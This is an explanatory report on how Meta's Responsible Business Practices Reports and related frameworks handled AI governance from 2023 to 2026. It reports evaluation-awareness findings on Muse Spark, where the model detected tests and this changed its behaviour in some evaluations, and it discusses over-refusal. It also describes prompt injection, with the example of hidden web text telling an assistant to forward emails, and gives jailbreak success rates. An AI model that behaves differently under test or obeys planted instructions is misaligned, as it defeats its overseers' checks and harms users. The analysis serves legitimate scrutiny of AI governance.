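# AI Governance in Meta's Responsible Business Practices Reports

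## The first report, 2023: responsible AI before Llama

The Responsible Business Practices Report describes the social, environmental and governance conduct of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta published the first edition in July 2023 and further editions in 2024 and 2025. The reports cover the whole company, from carbon emissions and tax to diversity and content moderation, and artificial intelligence is one topic among many. Over the same years, Meta became a leading developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Outsiders can download the weights (the trained parameters) of its Llama models under Meta's licence.

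Many large companies publish reports like this, often called "sustainability" or "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) reports. Meta publishes its report voluntarily and decides what goes in it. The first edition, Meta's *2023 Responsible Business Practices Report* (2023), has 131 numbered pages and opens with a letter from Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs, and Jennifer Newstead, then chief legal officer. The title gives the edition year, but the report describes work from 2022, the reporting year, except where Meta notes otherwise.

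Meta organizes the report under four pillars of business conduct: how the company runs its own operations, from governance and privacy to energy use; how it treats employees, suppliers and local communities; how it designs its products; and how people can use those products to do good. AI comes under the third pillar, titled "build responsibly". Clegg and Newstead name AI and the metaverse, Meta's project for immersive virtual worlds, as the two major technological waves ahead, and the report gives five pages to the metaverse and two to AI.

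The report draws on two sets of reporting standards. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) issues numbered disclosures on an organisation's economic, environmental and social impacts. Disclosure 305-1, for example, covers direct greenhouse gas emissions. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote shorter lists for investors, one per industry, of matters likely to affect a company's finances. Meta used the list for internet and media services. It prepared the report "in reference to" the GRI standards, the looser of two options, which lets a company choose which disclosures to report. Meta's launch post, however, described the data index as prepared "in accordance with" GRI, the wording for the stricter option, which requires a company to meet all the applicable requirements.

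Neither the GRI index nor the SASB index in the 2023 edition has an item on AI. The GRI entries include procurement, tax, energy, water, biodiversity, employment and political contributions. The SASB entries cover the energy and water use of hardware, privacy, data security, the workforce, and competition. Meta could have completed both indexes without mentioning an AI model, so it chose what to publish about AI and in what form.

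### The AI pages

On page 69, Meta places AI at "the very heart" of its work, citing its use in ranking posts in Facebook's News Feed and tackling hate speech and misinformation. In both cases the system sorts or labels material that people have already posted. Meta (2024) later called this "Classic AI" in a submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, to distinguish it from generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. On page 79 of the 2023 report, Meta describes other systems of this kind, including some that look for bullying and a machine learning tool that identifies posts by people at risk of suicide. It also concedes that its systems can struggle to recognise bullying without knowing the people involved, a franker statement of a limitation than anything on the AI pages.

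Meta then writes that "five pillars" guide its responsible AI work. It does not list them. A link leads to a post from June 2021, before the company changed its name, in which Facebook (2021) set out *Facebook's five pillars of Responsible AI*:

- Privacy and security. An internal Privacy Review assesses the risks in how products, including those that use AI, collect, use and share people's information.
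- Fairness and inclusion. Products should treat people fairly and work equally well for everyone. A set of tools called Fairness Flow helps engineers look for certain statistical biases in models and in the labels used to train them.
- Robustness and safety. AI systems should behave as intended even under attack. An AI Red Team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems and so find their weaknesses, works on the systems that detect harmful content.
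- Transparency and control. People should know when and how AI makes decisions that affect them, and what they can do about it. The measures include "Why am I seeing this?" explanations for posts and ads, and model cards, which are short standardised documents describing a model.
- Accountability and governance. Humans should be able to monitor AI systems and step in where necessary. Users can appeal against many content removals, and the Responsible AI team had begun work on an impact assessment for AI.

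Facebook drew heavily on two earlier sets of principles, one from a European Commission expert group and one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The 2021 post also included aims that readers could later check. The Instagram Equity team hoped to have model cards for all Instagram models by the end of 2022, and the company wanted eventually to extend its bias measurements to all its AI products. The 2023 edition does not mention model cards, although it was an obvious place to report the outcome because its reporting year ended on the day of the deadline.

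Meta credits the work to a cross-disciplinary Responsible AI team whose mission is to help ensure that AI at Meta benefits people and society. In a March 2021 post, Facebook (2021) dated the team's creation to "several years ago". Meta does not give the team's headcount, budget or leader in the 2023 edition, or say whether the team could delay a product. Meta dispersed the team before the end of 2023.

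The report is more specific about the role of the Civil Rights Team, which contributes expertise, carries out technical, policy and legal assessments, and helps design technical solutions. In an example on page 20, the team helped build a "knowledge base" of topics that are harmless alone but can form a degrading stereotype when a recommendation system pairs them with a group of people. Meta worked to remove such pairings from its recommendations. The report gives no figures for how many Meta found or how often they still occur.

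Generative AI takes up one sentence. Meta writes that it is advancing the technology through fundamental and applied research "in open collaboration with the community", and explains that such systems work by predicting the next word or pixel. The accompanying link leads to a post on generating video from text. Meta does not mention misuse, testing a generative model before release, or who may use one.

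Page 70 covers fairness and inclusion, the only one of the five pillars that Meta discusses in detail on these pages. Meta reasons that human bias gets into training data, and that a model trained on that data can amplify stereotypes or work less well for some people than for others. Its solution is more diverse data, and it gives two examples.

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads the Speech Accessibility Project, in which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and two charities also take part. Meta says university researchers will record people whose disabilities affect their speech, remove identifying details and assemble a private dataset for training speech recognition systems. The other example is Casual Conversations, a dataset of more than 45,000 videos that Meta released in 2021 so that researchers could test whether vision and audio models are equally accurate across ages,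 genders, skin tones and lighting conditions. A second version covers more categories and countries. On page 55 Maxine Williams, the chief diversity officer, describes what is evidently this second version as containing over 25,000 videos of more than 5,000 people in seven countries, who stated their own age, gender and race.

Datasets like these can be used to test whether a model fails some groups more than others, but Meta does not report any results from testing its own models with them. The count of 45,000 videos is the only figure on the two pages that measures any of Meta's AI work, and it dates from the year before the reporting year.

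Much of the wording on these pages comes from a longer blog post of January 2023, *Meta's progress and learnings in AI fairness and transparency* (Meta, 2023). The post also covered two new datasets for measuring bias in language models, and a survey method that let Instagram users state their race without any single party, including Meta, being able to read an individual answer. It described a prototype "system card" explaining how a whole AI system works, and Open Loop, a programme in which companies try out draft AI rules with regulators. The AI pages of the report, published six months later, included none of this, so the post is the more informative source on Meta's responsible AI work in 2022.

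### The Variance Reduction System

The most concrete AI measure in the edition is the Variance Reduction System, which appears on page 80 in a passage on fairness in advertising. It is meant to correct imbalances in who sees an ad. When a landlord or an employer buys an ad on Facebook, the advertiser's settings define an eligible audience, and Meta's delivery system selects which of those people see it. Meta acknowledged in January 2023 that the result can be lopsided even when the settings are neutral, because people's interests, their activity and competition from other advertisers all influence delivery.

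Meta regularly measures who has seen a given ad, by age, gender and estimated race or ethnicity, and compares the result with the make-up of the eligible audience. If the two differ widely, the system adjusts delivery to bring them closer. It does this using reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning that improves by trial and error towards a set outcome. For example, if women made up half the eligible audience for a housing ad but only 30 per cent of the people who had seen it so far, the system would adjust later showings to narrow that gap of 20 percentage points.

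Meta estimates race with a version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a statistical method that combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the area where a person lives. The system receives only group totals, never an individual's age, gender or estimated race. Meta began with housing ads and planned to extend the system to job and credit ads.

Meta writes in the report that it "worked with the Department of Justice" to develop this technology. In January, Meta had said more plainly that it designed the system as part of a settlement with the department, alongside continuing work with the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Someone who read only the report could easily mistake a legal obligation for a voluntary partnership. Meta also does not state in the report how large a gap the system tolerates, how many ads it had covered, or whether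 audiences had become more representative.

### Who oversees AI

Page 17 briefly describes the board's governance guidelines, and page 18 sets out who is responsible for "responsible business". The board's Audit & Risk Oversight Committee has primary oversight. Below it are two executive sponsors, the president of global affairs and the chief legal officer, then a committee of experts and leaders from across the company that meets at least quarterly, and then an ESG team. The board committee regularly reviews financial and enterprise risks, legal compliance, ESG risks, cybersecurity and "other risks, as needed". AI could fall under several of these headings, but Meta does not assign it to any.

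The report comes closest to setting out a line of accountability on page 19, where Meta writes that human rights guide how it builds, tests and deploys products that use AI, and recognises the importance of the OECD's AI principles. Its Human Rights Policy Team answers to the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee. Meta mentions published human rights assessments on the Philippines and on Israel and Palestine, but no assessment of an AI model.

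Privacy has a much firmer structure. It has its own board committee, which meets quarterly, and two chief privacy officers, one for product and one for public policy. An independent assessor also reports under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. On climate, the holders of three named posts brief the board committee at least once a year.

AI also has little prominence among what Meta calls its priority topics, the issues it judged most significant for its business and for the outside world. The 26 topics include operational waste, tax practices and accessibility, but not AI. "Develop responsible AI" is one of six bullet points that define the topic of responsible design of apps and services.

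The 2023 edition sets no target for Meta's AI work. It publishes no results from testing a model, no criteria for deciding whether to release one, and no account of an AI system that went wrong. Its environmental pages do include both targets and unfavourable results. Meta commits to net zero emissions across its value chain in 2030 and to halving workplace emissions from their 2019 level, and it reports that its total emissions rose 46 per cent in 2022.

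### Llama and the time lag

The 2023 edition never mentions Llama. Meta released the first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023 and Llama 2, which businesses could also use, in July. The report came out the same month, and Meta (2023) had already circulated its announcement through the news service 3BL Media on 17 July. Both models came out after the reporting year, so on a strict reading Meta had no reason to include them.

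The reporting period only partly explains the omission, though. The report wasn't strictly limited to 2022, since it includes Meta's headcount at the end of March 2023 and the January 2023 launch of an app for tracking food waste in its offices. It also omits OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta released during the reporting year. By Meta's account, this was the first model with 175 billion parameters to be opened to the wider AI research community, and Meta published a model card for it along with the code and details of its development. Whether to give outsiders access to powerful language models would become the central question about Meta's AI governance. Meta already faced that decision in 2022 but did not treat it as a matter of responsible business.

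### What outsiders checked

Assurance is a check of a company's claims by an independent body. Meta says on page 102 of the report that no third party has assured or verified the contents "unless otherwise noted". It adds that the figures are unaudited estimates and that its goals are aspirational.

The report notes some exceptions to its general disclaimer. Apex Companies, an outside firm, audited the 2022 environmental data, and Meta links to the certificates. In the separately published data index, Meta (2023) answers the GRI disclosure on external assurance with a single link to that environmental verification. The privacy programme has its independent assessor. Meta notes no outside check for the AI pages, so the disclaimer applies to them. Much of their content would give an auditor little to test. Apex could check a carbon dioxide figure against meter readings and invoices, but a statement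 that a team exists to help AI benefit society has no comparable measure.

Of the report's claims about AI, the one on content moderation comes closest to being independently assured. Meta reports that hate speech makes up about 0.02 per cent of the content people view on Facebook, and calls AI a crucial part of its enforcement. Outside assessors check the separate enforcement reports in which Meta publishes such metrics. But the percentage reflects the work of human reviewers as well as software, so it does not show how well the AI performs. Meta also reprints enforcement figures in this report's own data index, but does not say whether anyone checked the reprinted figures. The index shows the number of hate speech items Meta acted on at Facebook falling from 16.4 million in the second quarter of 2022 to 1.3 million in the third, then rising to 13.4 million in the fourth, with no explanation.

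## The 2024 and 2025 reports: Llama and its safety tools

Meta left Llama out of the 2023 edition but put it first in its account of the 2024 edition. Meta published the 2024 edition, which covers its work in 2023, on 20 September 2024. It introduced the report in a launch post, *Unlocking Potential* (2024), and published part of it separately as a *Data index*. The third edition, "Built to connect", covers 2024 and has a web page headed *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* (2025). The claims below come from the post, the index and the web page, not from the main chapters of the two reports, so they show what Meta chose to highlight and may omit details in those chapters.

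### The 2024 edition: access as the theme

In the launch post, Meta writes that it made progress in 2023 towards "general intelligence that's accessible to all" by releasing Llama. It doesn't define general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. A year earlier, Meta had devoted one sentence to generative AI.

The phrase combines two aims, building such a system and letting everyone use it. Releasing Llama's weights mainly serves the second. In the post, Meta does not discuss what dangers a general intelligence might bring or when it would decide not to release a model. Meta published its first policy on that question, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025.

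In its launch post for the 2024 edition, Meta lists eight highlights, and the first two concern AI: access to Llama and the launch of the AI Alliance. Social Media Today, a trade news site, also called AI the main focus of the 144-page report. But in the passage it quotes, Meta presents bringing the metaverse to life as the vision behind all its technologies, with AI helping to make them more social, useful and immersive. In the data index, Meta describes its business activities at some length, mostly in terms of the metaverse, and doesn't mention AI.

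Meta says in the post that people had downloaded its models more than 170 million times since their release, but it gives no date for the count. Two months later, Fortune (2024) put the total at over 600 million. Either downloads more than tripled in that time, Meta's figure was already old, or the two counts covered different things.

A download count measures reach but not the number of users, because one engineer may download several versions and an automated system may fetch the same model many times. Meta sees reach as a benefit in itself, since it believes that access to advanced AI can "unlock potential" for people around the world. A free model does let a university or a small firm do things it could not otherwise afford. But every copy also carries the model's faults, so the 170 million downloads would matter just as much if one of the models turned out to be dangerous. To show that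 it had released Llama responsibly, Meta would need different figures, such as how often the models failed safety tests or how many developers ran a safety filter alongside them, and it gives neither in the post.

The other number is the membership of the AI Alliance, which Meta says it launched with more than 50 companies and organisations to speed up responsible AI innovation. This figure is more relevant to responsibility, but it doesn't show what the members agreed to do. The highlight about Lantern in the same list does explain what members do. Meta describes it as a programme in which technology companies share signals about accounts that break child safety rules.

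The launch post for Meta's report covering 2023 does not mention the company's safety work on Llama that year. In December 2023, Meta launched Purple Llama, a project to give developers free safety tools, with the first versions of Llama Guard and CyberSecEval. The name comes from "purple teaming", a security practice that combines attack (red) and defence (blue).

### Governance in the 2024 data index

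Meta states in the data index that it did not update its priority topics in 2023, the year it began releasing Llama models. "Develop responsible AI" is still only a bullet point under responsible design.

The chain of responsibility also stayed much the same, with the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee at its head. Meta adds that the board reviews the report each year before publication, and that Kate Kelly, the corporate secretary, directs the ESG team. It says the committee's remit includes human and civil rights risks, but does not mention AI there. However, the proxy statement that Meta (2024) sent shareholders before the 2024 annual meeting included a letter in which the lead independent director named AI, along with child safety and human rights, among the "key and evolving risks" that the board oversees.

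Meta repeats its 2023 disclaimer about outside checks. Under external assurance, it links to one accountants' review, which it keeps with its sustainability documents. In the rest of the index, Meta gives detailed information where the reporting standards call for it. It reports 7,445,621 metric tons of indirect emissions from its value chain, a fine of 1.2 billion euros from the Irish data protection regulator for transferring personal data to the United States, and more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy at the end of 2023. The standards still had no item on how Meta's AI models had performed, and Meta gives no comparable figure for AI safety staff.

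One of the eight highlights in the launch post is a completed assessment of Meta's most serious human rights risks. In its August 2026 human rights report, Meta (2026) dates this assessment to 2022 and uses it as the basis for reporting on 2025. The assessment covers eight groups of rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. These are broad enough to cover many harms from a chatbot, but Meta drew up the list before it had released a Llama model.

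### The 2025 edition: "Reliable and secure AI"

On the web page for the 2025 edition, Meta lists four "spotlight topics": sustainability, AI, digital well-being and human rights. In the one-sentence AI item, "Reliable and secure AI", Meta says it updated open source developer tools, including Llama Guard 2 and CyberSecEval, and introduced Code Shield, which developers can use to make insecure code less likely.

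This is more concrete than anything in the 2024 launch post, because a developer can download the named tools and try them. But it was out of date as a description of 2024. Meta had announced these tools with Llama 3 in April. By July, when it released Llama 3.1, it had moved on to Llama Guard 3 and CyberSecEval 3 and added Prompt Guard, a filter against attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. The page omits all three, although they fell within the reporting year.

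The heading also marks a change of wording. In April 2024, Meta wrote on the equivalent page, *Our approach to responsible business*, which still promoted the 2023 edition, that its development process "starts with responsible AI and design principles". The 2025 page contains neither the phrase "responsible AI" nor the five pillars that Meta set out in 2021. "Reliable and secure" is narrower. It roughly matches one pillar, robustness and safety, and the security half of another, but does not obviously cover fairness, which took up half of the AI pages in 2023.

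Meta continued to use the term "responsible AI." It kept "Develop responsible AI" in the data index of the 2024 edition, and in August 2026 it was still using "Continuing responsible AI innovation" as a heading in its human rights report. The 2025 web page shows that Meta shifted from advertising principles to advertising security tools, but the page alone doesn't show whether the report itself still refers to the five pillars.

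The page's other mention of AI is under human rights. Meta writes that, to prepare for the 2024 elections, it "worked to manage AI risks", enforced its rules on voter interference, disrupted hostile networks, provided transparency about political advertising and directed voters to reliable information. It doesn't say which AI risks it meant. The best-known worry was that people would use AI to fabricate images, audio or video of candidates, but Meta gives no count of such fakes and no example of one it caught. Because Meta reports only its efforts and no results, outsiders have nothing in the statement to check.

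The claim also describes policies that Meta soon changed. In January 2025, the company announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and move to notes written by users. Meta (2025) noted that its human rights report on 2024 did not cover that January's policy changes. Readers of the 2025 edition need to keep the same limit in mind.

Meta appears to have published the 2025 edition in the second half of the year. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025), which tracks companies' commitments, still listed the 2024 edition in July. The index lists the Responsible Business Practices Report only under human rights reporting. Its entry on responsible AI instead uses extracts from a September 2024 blog post and from Meta's page on the Frontier AI Framework.

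### How the tools work

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify text. A developer places it between the user and the main model, where it labels each request safe or unsafe and identifies the kind of hazard if it finds one. The developer's software then passes the request on or refuses it. Llama Guard can also check the main model's answer before the user sees it, since an innocent-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer. Developers can adapt the hazard categories, which come from MLCommons, an industry group that develops shared tests for AI.

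Code Shield similarly scans the code a model has produced for known insecure patterns, so that the developer can block it or warn the user. Language models can produce insecure code because they learn to program from code people have written, some of which has security holes. A common example is a program that puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, which lets an attacker type a command of their own.

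CyberSecEval is a set of tests that a developer runs on a model to find out how it behaves, not a filter. The AI company Hugging Face explains in *CyberSecEval 2* that one group of tests measures how often a model suggests code with weaknesses from a standard industry catalogue, both when it completes a programmer's half-written code and when it follows an instruction. Others measure whether a model will help with a cyberattack, whether an attacker can abuse a connected tool that runs code, and how vulnerable the model is to prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. For instance, a web page might contain invisible text telling an AI assistant to forward the user's emails, and a vulnerable assistant asked only to summarise the page would forward them.

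Meta published results from these tests in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024). Its researchers found that the models they tested, including the largest Llama 3 model, failed the code completion tests 31 per cent of the time. Prompt injection succeeded against the largest Llama 3 model in 22 per cent of tests and against a much smaller one in 19 per cent, rates the researchers called comparable to those of similar models. Llama 3 models were also susceptible to complying with clearly malicious prompts. The researchers recommended Code Shield for the code completion failures, and Prompt Guard and careful application design for prompt injection.

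The reports' AI sections have lacked unfavourable, specific and repeatable figures like these since 2023. These figures fall within the reporting year of the 2025 edition, but on that edition's web page Meta names the test suite without giving the scores.

### What Meta leaves to developers

On the 2025 page, Meta accurately describes these as tools that developers "can use", because a downloaded Llama model works without any of them. Meta distributes the tools separately from the models, through its own site and the code-sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub. It has since added Llama Guard 4, which handles images as well as text.

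Meta sets out the resulting division of labour in its *Responsible Use Guide*, a handbook for developers who build on Llama. Meta trains the original model and tests it before release. For Llama 3.1, Meta said it was expanding its evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful output) and protective measures, including those against catastrophic risks. Most of the guide covers what the developer does next. The developer decides what content the product should allow, prepares data and trains the model further, using ratings from people or from another AI system. The developer then does more red teaming, tests whether an attacker can extract private information, filters inputs and outputs, and gives users a way to report problems. Llama Guard is one way to do the filtering.

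Meta adds safeguards itself when it runs a model, as it does for Meta AI, its Llama-based assistant on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In the September 2024 post that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quoted, Meta said it stops the assistant from identifying people in photographs that users upload by training the model to recognise such requests and by filtering its answers. A company that downloads a Llama model that can interpret images has to decide for itself whether to add a similar filter.

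Meta has a reasonable case for splitting the work this way. It says it wants developers to be able to customise a model for their needs, and safety settings are part of that. The guide has a section on the trade-off between alignment and helpfulness. A model that refuses anything doubtful will also refuse many legitimate requests, and settings that suit a children's tutoring app would be useless to a security firm that studies malware. Unlike Meta, the developer knows the users and the setting. Some defences also have to be in the application. If an assistant has no permission to send emails, hidden instructions to send one will fail, whatever the model does.

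Meta's other argument is that openness lets more people work on safety. In the September 2024 post, it wrote that working with outside researchers, security experts and other companies on shared safety tools "maximizes the power of the AI community" to develop safe and useful models. More people can look for faults in a model they can download than in one they can only reach through a company's website, and they can also use the safety tools on other developers' models.

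Both arguments assume that the developer wants a safe product. That is a fair assumption for a bank building a customer service chatbot, since the bank has a reputation to protect, but not for someone who downloads a model to write scam messages. That person will not install Llama Guard, so the only protection is the safety training Meta gave the model. Further training of the sort the guide describes can change the model's behaviour for the worse as easily as for the better, and Meta cannot recall downloaded copies. The tools help careful developers but do little to limit deliberate misuse.

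How much Llama's safety tools help in practice depends on how many developers use them, and Meta gives no figure for that in the 2024 launch post or on the 2025 page. Meta has counted downloads of the Llama models, and a similar count for Llama Guard would allow at least a rough comparison.

### The three editions side by side

| Edition | Reporting year | Main AI theme | Safeguards named | Governance bodies named | Numbers given on AI |
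|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (full report) | 2022 | Fairness and inclusion | Variance Reduction System for ads; none for generative AI | Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, Responsible AI team, Civil Rights Team, Human Rights Policy Team | 45,000 videos in a fairness dataset |
| 2024 (launch post and data index) | 2023 | Open access to Llama | None for Llama | Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, ESG team; neither has a stated AI remit | Over 170 million downloads; more than 50 AI Alliance members |
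| 2025 (web page) | 2024 | Security tools for developers | Llama Guard 2, CyberSecEval, Code Shield | None | None |

Outsiders can examine the safeguards in the last row more easily than those in the first, because anyone can download and test them, while only Meta can observe the Variance Reduction System in operation. The table lists fewer governance bodies over time and none for 2025, but this is weak evidence that Meta's oversight changed, because a web page has less room to describe committees than a full report.

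### No sign of a 2026 edition

Meta does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. The first two editions came out in July and September, but on 23 November 2026 Meta's page still offered the 2025 report. Meta has not announced an end to the series. In its August 2026 human rights report, it listed the Responsible Business Practices Report among its annual reporting and linked to the same page.

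Because of the delay, the reports lag well behind the company's products. The 2025 page is about tools for Llama, but in Meta's announcement of its third-quarter 2026 results (Meta, 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg singled out the launch of Muse and Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's "first frontier model". No edition yet covers the year 2025 or these models.

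## What Meta did outside the reports, 2023 to 2026

### The Responsible AI team

In the 2023 edition, Meta credited its Responsible AI team with the company's work in this field. About four months after that edition came out, in November 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to the group that runs the computing systems behind them. Meta said it wanted these employees closer to the products under development, and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

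The explanation is partly convincing, because a specialist who sits with the engineers can object to a design in its first week, while a central team may not see it until shortly before launch. But a specialist in a product group also answers to managers who want the product out, and no central team remains to compare one product with another. Meta never said whether the old team could delay a launch, so it is hard to tell how much influence was lost. Meta broke up the team during the reporting year of the 2024 edition but mentions this in neither the launch post nor the data index.

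### The Frontier AI Framework

In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies about their most advanced models. On 3 February 2025 it published its own policy under those commitments, the Frontier AI Framework. Meta signed the commitments during the year covered by the 2025 edition, but it mentions neither them nor the framework on that edition's web page.

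Version 1.1 of the framework (Meta, 2025) covers catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. A risk qualifies only if there is a plausible path to the harm and the harm would be vast, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond repair. The policy therefore excludes harms that people can already cause without the model, and harms that build up slowly and can be repaired.

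For each catastrophe, Meta writes a "threat scenario", a chain of events that could bring it about. In one, software breaks into a fully patched company network and steals its secrets with no human help, for much less than criminals charge for the service. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need to carry out the scenario, tests for them, and uses the results to assign the model one of three risk levels.

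Meta rates a model as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta then stops development and limits access to a few experts. A high rating means the model gives significant uplift, or extra help, towards a scenario without making it possible. Meta keeps such a model inside a core research team until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Meta can release models rated moderate.

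These rules leave Meta a good deal of discretion. It has no numerical measure of uplift because it considers the science of testing not yet good enough, so senior staff make the final judgement. A critical rating can also change without any change to the model. If Meta finds another barrier between the scenario and the catastrophe, it adds new scenarios to the framework and rates the model again. "A leadership team", whose members Meta does not identify, makes the final decision on release.

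Version 1.1 carries the date of the framework's first publication, and Meta calls it the first iteration. Meta substantially revised the framework in version 2, in April 2026. That July, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks company policies, logged a change to Meta's web page about the framework, but Meta had only swapped one news link for another.

### Automated reviews and chatbot rules

The framework covers only the rarest and worst outcomes. Meta also changed its ordinary rules for AI in 2025, starting with content moderation in January. It focused its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and waited for user reports before acting on lesser ones. It also greatly raised the confidence its systems need to remove a post, according to its human rights report on 2025. This should reduce wrongful removals but leave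 up more posts that break the rules. In the 2023 edition, Meta had presented AI detection of bullying and hate speech as one of its main contributions to safety.

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had examined planned changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for harm to privacy, minors and society. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. NPR also reported that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones.

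How reassuring that answer is depends on how cases get labeled low-risk. If the label depends on the product team's own answers, a team that overlooks a danger will also steer its product away from the people most likely to notice it. The labeling matters for the reports because the first of Meta's five pillars of responsible AI relies on its Privacy Review. Version 2 of the framework, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, describes a mandatory risk review for all new launches but does not say how many of the reviews involve a person.

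Three months later, in August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and conceded that enforcement had been uneven.

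Meta had written rules and a process for approving them, and the process let these passages through. A company report that lists committees and policies would not have revealed the problem, because the system would have appeared to work.

In its human rights report on 2024, published four months after the Reuters story, Meta writes that it had refined its internal guidelines for testing acceptable model output so that they fit real use better and align with international human rights standards. It doesn't name the guidelines, so they may not be the ones Reuters obtained. In the report on 2025, Meta describes new protections for teenagers. It was designing its AI products to respond safely to prompts about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, and it announced controls that would let parents see what topics their children discuss with the chatbots. Meta doesn't mention the withdrawn rules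 in its entries on children or on AI.

### Version 2 and the first closed model

On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced the Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version more rigorous and said the standards applied to open models, closed models and models that customers use on Meta's servers through an API.

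Version 2 adds a third risk area, loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and can't regain that ability. Meta watches for the failure of two safeguards rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow from loss of control. The safeguards are the ability to evaluate a model before release and the ability to monitor it afterwards. Evaluation would fail, for example, if a model could recognise a test and behave well only during it.

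The risk levels kept their names, but the tests and the consequences changed:

| Level | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta develops the model only if risks are at acceptable levels. |
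| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario. Meta does not release it, and works to reduce the risk to moderate. | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta releases the model once tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift. Meta can release it. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta can release it. |

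Version 2 covers more dangers. Its test, "substantially contribute", is easier to meet than version 1.1's "uniquely enable", and the network in its break-in scenario needs only typical security rather than the best available. Meta also replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". This change is smaller than the new wording suggests, because version 1.1 already let Meta resume work or release a model after reducing the risk, but it removes the presumption against going ahead. Meta also dropped the rule that only a core research team may use a high-risk model, and instead promises tighter control over access to the weights.

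Version 2 is much clearer about who decides. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk set the risk level before safeguards are applied, and a release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The 2023 edition did not assign responsibility for AI to any particular executive. Both officers work for Meta, though, and outside experts take part only "where appropriate". Meta also commits to publishing a safety report with each major release and a description of how it intends its models to behave, and says it is developing a protocol for employees to report breaches anonymously.

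The first model under these rules was Muse Spark, which Meta launched the same day. It came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division less than a year old. Meta kept the model's weights private, a break from its Llama policy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that Llama had a middling reception and that Zuckerberg promised the new family would also include open models.

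Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, contains evidence of a kind missing from the AI parts of the Responsible Business Practices Reports. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help someone seeking chemical or biological weapons, so it rated that risk high. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect and deter persistent misuse. The finished product refused 98 per cent of one set of hazardous biology and chemistry prompts and 99.4 per cent of another. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model inside Meta AI.

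Other results were less favourable. Attackers who adapted their prompts over several turns got past Muse Spark's defences 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 37.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one test of hidden instructions, attacks on Muse Spark succeeded 11.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent or less for its rivals. Meta pointed out that the product did not yet give the model the connected tools that most such attacks exploit.

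Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark showed signs of detecting that it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined. This matters for Meta's new loss-of-control category because a model that detects a test may behave differently in use. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the launch decision. Meta also acknowledged that behavioural tests alone could not rule out a model capable enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

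### AI in the two human rights reports

The human rights reports Meta published in December 2025 and August 2026 accompany the Responsible Business Practices Report and cover AI in more detail. The first, which covers 2024, has a six-page chapter on AI. The second, which covers 2025, has a subsection on AI of less than two pages under "Issues spotlight". Meta says it shortened the second report. The main text shrank by about half, but the space for AI shrank proportionally more.

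The argument for open models also disappeared from the AI pages. In the earlier chapter, Meta says developers had downloaded Llama models more than 650 million times by the end of 2024, and argues that openness serves human rights. It says open models allow outside scrutiny, and that developers can adapt them to local languages and build smaller, cheaper versions. It also says open models resist censorship, because a person can run a downloaded copy offline even if a government later demands restrictions. Meta does not discuss the drawback that it cannot recall downloaded copies.

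Meta writes more frankly there about needless refusals, which it treats as a human rights problem because they limit access to information. It says it has worked to reduce them since Llama 3. It also made protections against some offensive but lawful speech optional for developers, while keeping basic protections against child exploitation material in the models themselves.

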